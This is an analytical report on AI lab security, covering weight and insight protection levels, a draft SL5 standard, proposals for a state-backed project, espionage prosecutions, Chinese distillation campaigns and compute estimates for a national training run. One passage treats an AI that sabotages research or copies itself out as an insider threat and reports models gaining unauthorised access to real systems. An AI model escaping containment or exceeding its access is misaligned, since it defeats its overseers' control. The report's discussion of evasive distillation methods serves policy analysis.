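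The draft's building requirements borrow from American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The buildings would have shielding to contain radio signals and entrances with two sets of interlocking doors, and wireless devices would be banned.

Secure AI chips would decrypt a model's weights only inside the processor and refuse to run unauthorised code. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips do not meet this standard, because some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor in the host computer, and manufacturers do not design chips to resist physical attacks. Because hardware features take years to develop, a government that took over a lab in an emergency would inherit the weaknesses of its chips.

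Staff would be divided into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. The draft describes this as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leaves open whether it would be enough. Companies might need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

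Under the supply chain requirements, the developer would inspect components for tampering and hold all outside data in a separate area until screening it for content meant to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker, so anyone who adopted this part of the standard would be relying partly on research that has not yet succeeded.

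RAND assumed that companies need their models online to serve customers, which makes isolation expensive. Thiergart and colleagues consider a lab that is close to fully automating AI research and would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. Such a lab could isolate the model at a lower cost, but it would still need money for chips and might have to sell a weaker model while keeping the best one isolated.

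The same defences could help contain a model that tried to escape. The draft treats an AI that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but does not yet include measures designed specifically for such an AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake in another organisation's test environment gave the models internet access. According to RAND, human attackers also exploit configuration mistakes.

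### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect an algorithmic insight. At one megabyte a second, an attacker could copy out a written training recipe in less than a second, and a researcher could just remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's method to insights and identified 44 attack vectors. Their experts rated human weaknesses, including staff who say too much at conferences or social events, as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, even amateurs.

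A developer adopting any of the five proposed insight security levels would also need suitable protection for its weights, because a stolen model can reveal some of the methods used to make it. The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, divided networks and a programme to detect disloyal staff. At the fourth and fifth, researchers might work in shielded facilities, undergo government-standard vetting and accept restrictions on travel and communication.

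The main principle is compartmentalisation, which Groves used in the Manhattan Project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because the restrictions have to cover conversations and documents as well as the one large file that holds the weights.

A company might therefore choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights, if it thinks attackers want the weights more. Aschenbrenner, who values American labs' insights very highly, would consider this a serious mistake. If he is right, a state project that secured its weights perfectly would still face the harder task of protecting its insights.

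Models may also produce discoveries worth stealing, and a thief who took one might not need the model that helped to find it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that America's National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a "significant threat" to encryption from unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies, although officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports that an adversary that stole the discoveries, or made them itself, could in theory decrypt a great deal of sensitive Western data.

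### A national sprint

The most ambitious plan for reaching SL5 comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The plan, whose authors include people who had worked on the RAND scale, calls for a national effort that the White House would coordinate over two to three years. Government agencies would help companies find software flaws, develop tamper-resistant hardware, screen staff and learn about foreign threats. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers cannot copy.

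The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre was feasible, then build small pilot sites that could run models but not do their main training, and finally build full-scale facilities. IFP estimates that the full-scale stage would cost tens of billions of dollars, but gives no total for the programme. The two to three years are for coordinating the work, and the data centres might not be finished by then. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is close to when Aschenbrenner expects the state project to be under way, so a government that waited for a crisis to start would probably be too late.

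IFP argues on economic grounds that companies will spend too little on security if left alone. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its models, and it may fall behind if it pays for strong security while its competitors do not. This is a sound argument for subsidies or rules that apply to every company, but a weaker one for public ownership. IFP nevertheless wants the government to own the full-scale facilities, with private partners helping to run them, as they do at American national laboratories. The companies' most valuable models would then be in government buildings, and the government would control access to them. A country could get much of the way to a state-backed project like this without deciding to nationalise a lab.

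The proposal aims for what IFP calls optionality, meaning the country would develop the tools without having to use all of them immediately. This makes the plan easier to accept, because companies could continue at full speed until the danger was clear. The risk is that whoever decides when to switch to SL5 waits too long, because the switch would slow a lab down just when its lead seemed most valuable.

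### Where the companies stand

In its published security standard for its third safety level, Anthropic promises strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the standard, criticises Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources it will devote to containment, with no measurable threshold.

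Anthropic repeated in an August 2026 risk report that the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using newly developed attacks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, says the company admitted that neither it nor any other frontier developer could protect its weights from either group. The number of people excluded from the standard depends on who counts as an insider, because a cloud provider's staff may be able to reach machines that run a model without having permission to see its weights.

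Anthropic also listed ten of its controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights and a ban on unapproved software. Some of these resemble measures that RAND places at SL4. A company can have them and still be below SL3, because it has to meet all of a level's requirements to reach it. The public version of the report omits Anthropic's caveats for six of the ten controls and does not identify which six.

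Anthropic expects its models to become harder to protect from theft. New data centres with uneven security give attackers more targets. Its efforts to stop misuse may also make theft more attractive, since a rival that can no longer copy a model through distillation or get around customer checks has more reason to steal the weights.

IFP found other companies' promises weaker when it made its proposal. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI named no concrete security measures for a comparable danger. Companies often revise these policies, so the criticism may not apply to the current ones.

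Later in 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen now directs research at a think tank and wants more government involvement, so she is not neutral. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs could do much more and that the government should require them to.

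Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to work together on the problem. OpenAI said that security was a priority and that it had many layers of protection, some using AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Neither company offered a different rating in its reply.

The rating is believable even though its sources are anonymous, because Anthropic had already admitted that its security standard leaves out sophisticated insiders. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a company with that gap could easily fall just short of it. But RAND designed its levels as rough guides rather than a compliance test, so two competent reviewers could rate the same company differently.

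CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. This adds only a little evidence, because getting into a company's systems is much less than reaching its weights. But if three people could manage the first step, a state presumably could too.

Gladstone AI, an American firm, warned in its 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project* that American labs and data centres were exposed to Chinese spying. The report relied mainly on interviews. Insiders may tell an interviewer about weaknesses that their employers would not publish, but people who are alarmed about security are also more likely to talk, and readers cannot check an anonymous account. RAND also used interviews, but it published its questions and supported most of its attack vectors with documented cases. Gladstone's findings are best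 treated as leads for an auditor to follow up, and they do not show how common the weaknesses are.

### Whether states keep secrets better

If companies are at about SL3, a government could reasonably claim that it would do better, but there is reason to doubt it. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes several American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, as well as Google and Microsoft.

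Iran kept the computers that controlled its uranium centrifuges at Natanz off the internet, but the Stuxnet worm still reached them, probably on removable drives. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility.

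The Natanz attack shows that isolation does not stop a capable state from sabotaging a system. It is less informative about theft, because the attackers only had to get a small program in, whereas a thief of model weights would also have to get terabytes out, past any limits the developer had set on outgoing data. The attackers also had trouble keeping the operation secret, since the worm spread far beyond Natanz and outsiders analyzed it.

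In 2013 Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of secret NSA documents. He worked for a contractor, and the government had vetted him and given him a top-secret clearance. To show how much hacking states do, RAND cites 231 offensive cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011, a figure from a newspaper story based on documents he leaked. Aschenbrenner expects a state AI project to work through contractors, and it would need many technical staff with broad access like Snowden's.

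The closest case to a theft of weights began in 2016, when a group called the Shadow Brokers started publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. Like weights, the tools were files that worked for whoever had a copy. In 2017 other attackers used one of them to help spread the WannaCry and NotPetya malware. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND, and NotPetya did an estimated $10 billion or more of damage. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools.

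These three cases show that state control doesn't guarantee secrecy. They can't show whether states keep secrets better than companies on average, because they are famous failures and governments rarely announce the secrets they have kept. An intelligence agency also attracts stronger attackers than most companies do. A fair comparison would need a company and an agency with equally valuable secrets and the same enemies, and no such comparison exists.

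A government still has advantages that a company lacks. It can prosecute people who leak classified information, investigate applicants more thoroughly and learn from its own spies what a rival is planning. These advantages would probably make a state project harder to rob than today's AI companies. But the NSA had all of them and still lost its tools, so nobody should plan on a state project's models staying secret. Most of these advantages could also help a private lab if the government shared them.

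### What strong security costs

Nobody seems to have measured how much SL4 or SL5 would slow AI research, but RAND says SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software could ease the conflict by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it. However, many researchers write and test code interactively, which the draft SL5 standard would prohibit inside a weight enclave. World Journal reports that Rosen told the Financial Times stronger security would slow the improvement of models and have a real economic cost.

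Whether strong security helps a developer keep its lead depends heavily on how much it slows the work. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its rival, strong security would slow its work by a quarter for two years, and a theft would erase its lead. The slowdown would cut the lead to six months. If strong security also cut the odds of theft to 10%, roughly the figure Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert gave, the average lead would be 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 months. Without the extra security, the developer would keep all 12 months unless its model was stolen, so strong security would give it a longer average lead only if the odds of theft were otherwise above 55%. If security slowed the work by only a tenth, the threshold would fall to 28%.

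The calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do, which is a reason to favour security even if the developer loses its lead. It also counts slower research only as a loss, and people who think AI is advancing too quickly would disagree.

Hiring would become harder as well. The draft SL5 standard calls for interviews with applicants and their references, close monitoring at work and restrictions that continue after people leave. IFP says proper screening may need exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear power as a precedent. A project that required government clearances could normally hire only American citizens, but many researchers at American labs are not citizens. Some of those who left might take what they knew to a rival.

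Strong security also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a developer is doing. Anthropic may be sensible to withhold its caveats, since they could help an attacker, but without them the public cannot judge how well the controls work. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah. Under the draft SL5 standard, evaluators without the highest clearance could enter the protected areas only with a constant escort who logged everything they did. A private lab would grant that clearance itself, so it would have a say in who could inspect it.

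## Recorded cases of theft, spying and copying

RAND's lists describe what a spy could do to an AI company. Court records and official statements are better evidence of what people have done. A conviction that a judge has reviewed is stronger evidence than a charge, and both are stronger than a government accusation not tested in court. Evidence that someone took a secret may also be much stronger than evidence that a foreign state was behind it.

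| Accused | What they allegedly took or sought | Status by November 2026 | Evidence of a state's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google engineer | Designs and software for AI supercomputers | Convicted of theft, appealing | Too weak for an espionage conviction, a judge ruled |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI engineer | Conversations in an executive meeting room | Charged, pleaded not guilty | Alleged Saudi contacts, but no charge of working for a state |
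| Three Silicon Valley engineers | Trade secrets from Google and other companies | Indicted | Data allegedly sent to Iran |
| Six Chinese AI companies | Abilities of American models, copied through their answers | Accused by American agencies | Chinese government "likely" aware, the agencies say |

### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 until spring 2023, he copied confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than 2,000 pages. The files described the chips that Google designs for AI, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A rival could use this knowledge to design better data centres, but would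 still need someone to manufacture the chips. The trade secrets in the case did not include any model's weights.

While Ding worked for Google, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that when Ding was in China promoting the company, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that Google detected and reported the copying. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began.

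In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. His lawyers had argued that many Google employees and contractors could open the same documents, and that nobody had shown he used them commercially, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). If that many people could open the documents, it reflects badly on Google's security.

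Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions in August. He had already ruled that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors had to prove only that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria decided that they had not proved this for the period when Ding copied the files. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

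The prosecution had some evidence of a link. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, months after the copying, so he could have acquired or feigned a patriotic motive after the theft. The evidence of a commercial motive was much stronger. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that Chhabria called it "overwhelming" in an earlier order.

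On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The sentence was longer than the zero to six months the guidelines recommended, but far below the ten-year maximum for each count. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

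The case shows that one employee could copy a leading company's secrets for about a year, with no sign that he needed a spy agency's help. This supports Aschenbrenner's low opinion of the labs' security more than his picture of a state attacker. Someone hoping to get rich in China can do some of the same damage as a Chinese agent, but screening for ties to foreign intelligence would be less likely to catch him.

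### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that staff often discussed confidential research and product plans in the room. OpenAI used its own models to help identify a suspect, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October and OpenAI fired him.

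Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) describes the evidence in the complaint. Someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife had asked how to build a continuous recorder, make it start when people spoke and encrypt its memory card. No camera covered the room when the device was installed, but OpenAI later added one, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. Security staff also found a similar device in a bag that held his wallet and identification.

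It is less clear whether the device captured anything. OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "no indications" that the employee improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have pointed to Saudi connections without charging Alfozan with working for Saudi Arabia. They say that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for an AI initiative there, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and child to fly home. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* says that investigators also reported searches in an OpenAI tool for meetings with a Saudi ministry and Humain, the kingdom's state AI company. In a filing quoted by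 The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, and that more charges might follow.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, though Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored. Alfozan's first lawyer said that the alleged conduct was out of character, that his client had booked his own flight in advance, and that people should not draw conclusions from Alfozan's nationality. A judge ordered Alfozan held, then released him in November on a $1 million bond. He has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

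In an earlier case, a jury in 2022 convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask the kingdom's critics. His conviction shows that a foreign government can recruit inside an American technology company. This makes the suspicion about Alfozan reasonable, but it is not evidence against him.

The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced charges of conspiracy, theft and obstruction of justice against Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies and of sending confidential data to places that included Iran. As with Ding, the data's destination would not by itself prove that a government had asked for it.

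If the accusation against Alfozan is true, it shows that an insider needs little equipment, since the recorder was a model that Amazon listed for $24. A limit on data leaving the servers would not have stopped the alleged recording, but the draft SL5 standard, which bans wireless devices and requires constant escorts, might have. A state project that hired only cleared citizens would have excluded Ding and Alfozan, who were permanent residents, along with many researchers who would never steal anything.

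### How distillation works

Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher), does not require an insider. A company might do it as follows.

1. The company chooses an ability, such as repairing faulty software, and prepares a large number of prompts that require it.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher through ordinary customer accounts and saves the answers. Where it can, it also collects the reasoning that the teacher writes out on the way to an answer.
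3. It removes bad answers. With software, it can run each program and keep those that pass a test.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same prompts.
5. It tests the student, finds where it is still weak, and writes more prompts for those areas.

In the fourth step, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln p. A probability of 10% gives an error of 2.3, and a probability of 80% gives an error of 0.22. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the average error over all the tokens, which makes its answers more like the teacher's.

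A company that distills another developer's model, by training its own model on the other's answers, never sees the original model's weights or learns how its developer trained it. The company also needs chips and a model that is already fairly capable, since a poor one cannot learn advanced programming from a few million examples. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The American complaint is about companies that distill someone else's model against the terms of use, often after hiding who they are.

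### The American accusations

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. That September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, gave a more detailed account in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

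According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers whose systems conceal a customer's details. They also used a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around the American companies' ban on users in China. To save money, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If one route closed, their software switched automatically to another.

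The agencies want American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altered answers could degrade a model trained on them without alerting its developer. But the agencies say the Chinese companies check answer quality to detect such countermeasures, so altering answers may not work for long. An American company that wrongly suspected an honest customer would also be selling that customer bad answers.

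The advisory says all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered or paid for the campaigns, since a government can know what its companies are doing and see no reason to stop them.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek copied 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of the 12 is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, so the agencies may have meant the updates, but the claim can't be right for the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to download. Three agencies with access to secret intelligence all support the main accusation, and these problems do not refute it, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory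 for exactly who copied what and when.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese ones. The committees held classified briefings and met AI developers, but they also drew on the September advisory, so their agreement with it is only partly independent. The chairmen's foreword also blames the Chinese government directly, claiming that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap", whereas the agencies had said only that the government was probably aware.

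DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge. In 2025 its researchers told the reviewers of their R1 paper for Nature that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web pages used in its training would have contained some AI-written text. DeepSeek has an interest in the dispute, and its statement came before the advisory and covers only one of the disputed models.

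### How much of China's progress copying explains

The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy and say it makes their work significantly faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. The price of the answers would probably not change that figure much, since ten billion tokens would cost $150,000 at an assumed $15 per million. Most of the saving would come from not having to do the research and pay the experts needed to produce equally good examples.

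Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the R1 paper, told Nature that he couldn't be certain DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's answers, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested its method was probably good enough without them. The method relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and improves through rewards for correct answers, so a company with enough chips can use it without another model's answers.

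The copied text is also small compared with a large model's training data. DeepSeek reported that it first trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. This share understates their value, because early training gives a model general knowledge of language and the world, while a much smaller set of good examples, added later, can teach it to write software or reason through a problem. Copying could therefore contribute a lot to the skills that customers pay for in a Chinese model, even if it contributes little to the model's general knowledge.

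Copying doesn't easily explain one fact in the House committees' own report. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Z.AI could not have bought ordinary access to Mythos Preview. It may have copied related skills from models that were on sale, since the agencies say that it took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, or it may have developed the ability mostly by itself. If it developed the ability itself, cutting off its access to American models would not have prevented that.

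A fair test would train the same student model with and without the copied answers and compare the results. The Chinese companies could run this test, but they have no reason to publish it. Without such a test, the best guess is that distillation helps followers catch up in particular skills, but that China would still have strong models if its companies stopped distilling. There is too little evidence to estimate how many months distillation saves them.

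American policymakers will probably not wait for a better estimate. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a commentator named Qian, who says that American beliefs about how China is catching up shape policy "whether fully substantiated or not". At a House hearing in June 2026, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a coordinated Chinese campaign that combined hacking, spies, academic work and investment. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that other witnesses and some lawmakers accepted that Beijing was trying to steal secrets but warned against treating students, researchers and private companies as suspects. The Ding case supports their caution, because the government treated a theft for a Chinese company as a theft for China and could not prove that it was one.

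### Guarding a model that is on sale

Even SL5 would not stop distillation, because distillation uses the answers that a developer sells to its customers. The developer can check identities, limit heavy users and hide the model's reasoning, but each measure makes the product worse or harder to buy for honest customers.

A company could also delay selling its model. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company then needs five months to collect the model's answers and train on them. If the Chinese company can keep up only by copying, it will be eight months behind. Keeping the model internal for a year would increase the gap to 17 months, but the American company would lose another nine months of sales.

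This gives Aschenbrenner an argument for a state project, since a government could pay for a model that nobody sells. The government would also have to keep the project's methods out of commercial products, or rivals could copy those products. Alternatively, it could restrict who may buy the most capable models without owning the companies that make them. Neither approach would help against a rival that had made most of its progress on its own.

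### Whether a state has stolen frontier weights

None of the convictions, charges or official accusations above involves a state stealing the weights of a leading company's frontier model. Ding took infrastructure designs, Alfozan is accused of trying to record conversations, and the Chinese companies allegedly collected models' answers.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may notice nothing. A company that does notice may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and an intelligence agency may keep quiet to protect the spy who told it about the theft. Many of RAND's experts thought such secrecy was normal for state attacks, and Fuchs went unsuspected for years.

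Known cases are also a biased sample, because careless thieves are easier to catch. Ding used a personal account with the company he was stealing from. A trained intelligence officer would presumably avoid that mistake, so professionals are probably underrepresented in the public record.

Hearing of no theft may be only weak evidence that none has happened, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model. If the public would hear of such a theft only 20% of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 26%. If the public would hear of it 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 8%. Given what RAND's experts said about secrecy, the first case seems closer to the truth.

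The distillation campaigns provide a little more evidence. If the agencies are right about them, the six Chinese companies probably did not have the weights of the models they were copying. A company with the weights of Claude or GPT could run the model on its own machines, and would have much less need to buy subscriptions through intermediaries and dodge attempts to block it. But a Chinese intelligence agency might have stolen a model and kept it for its own use, since sharing it with six companies would make the theft much harder to hide.

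## How large a national project could be

In Aschenbrenner's forecast, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for the project's chips and power. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that an American national project with a smaller budget could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (the arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model) by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used, and 500 times as many as the largest run when they published, which produced xAI's Grok 3.

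Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures the computing power behind AI, imagined a national project started by the government. It would take in private companies' computing power and spend about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They neither recommended such a project nor predicted one.

### From a budget to a training run

The calculation starts with money. Berg and Ho take NASA's spending at the height of Apollo as 0.8% of GDP, which was about $244 billion in 2025, and suppose that the project spends this much in each of three years. Four-fifths of it buys hardware. In 2025 a dollar of hardware bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and they expect that to improve by 30% a year. Chips manage only about 40% of their theoretical speed in practice, but developers can double the speed by using 8-bit numbers, which are less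 precise than 16-bit ones. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. Multiplied together, these give:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho then check the result against Nvidia's sales. If sales kept growing on trend, the United States would have chips equal to about 27 million H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. They calculate that running all of them for 100 days would provide about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their main estimate lies between the two results.

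Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would also need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. Berg and Ho expect chips to run short before power does, because power companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could probably concentrate it in one place.

The power estimate is the weakest step. Berg and Ho cut the figure to 40% because the chips reach only 40% of their theoretical speed, but a chip that is waiting for data still draws a lot of power. Without that cut, the demand is 18.5 GW, more than twice the planned gas capacity. OpenAI's fleet also suggests a higher figure. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data centres at the end of 2025 for chips equal to about 1.7 million H100s. At that rate, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would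 need about 30 GW, or 15 GW if chips became 40% more efficient in each of the next two years, as Berg and Ho expect. A project could spread the run over several sites, but the draft SL5 standard's limits on outgoing data might rule that out.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the training compute. The length of the run has the least room to grow, because a developer that trains for too long finishes with a model based on outdated chips and methods. Epoch AI found that longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that this source of growth may end around 2027.

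The size of the largest training run depends most on the share of the project's chips it gets, and Berg and Ho in effect assume it gets all of them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. On paper, each Blackwell does the work of about two and a half H100s, so the run used the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s. OpenAI's fleet was already seven times that size at the end of 2025, so the run used at most a seventh of it. If a national project also gave its largest run a seventh of its chips, the run would be about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Private companies may reach that size by the end of 2027 without government help, since Epoch AI puts the largest known run at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4 in 2025, and the growth of such runs at about five times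 a year.

The time a project would gain also depends on how fast the compute used in private training runs grows. Berg and Ho say a project could bring a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP forward by about two years. If private runs grew fourfold a year from Grok 3, they would reach that size about 20 months after the end of 2027, or about 12 months after if they grew fivefold.

Berg and Ho set aside most possible problems other than power supply. They assume ample money and political support, and leave open how secret the project would be. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that a huge government order would raise prices, and that developers need time for trial runs before a large one. They estimate only how much computing a project could do, not whether it would have enough good data and ideas to turn 10,000 times GPT-4's computing into a much more capable model.

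### How the forecast has aged

The forecast for chips now looks too low. By Epoch AI's estimate, the world's AI companies had bought chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the total had tripled in a year. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, equal to about 14 million H100s. If their holdings kept tripling every year, they passed 27 million in the second half of 2026, more than a year before Berg and Ho expected the whole country to reach that number. Some of those chips are abroad, and others had not yet been installed, but the country will probably have more than enough chips for the run.

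The budget is also out of date. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on data centres in 2027, more than Berg and Ho budgeted for a year of the entire national project.

Yet no company is close to putting 27 million H100s' worth of chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* names SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data centre in November 2026, and SpaceX's target for the site is the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, the site would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or twice as much with 8-bit numbers. Even the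 higher figure is less than a sixth of the national run.

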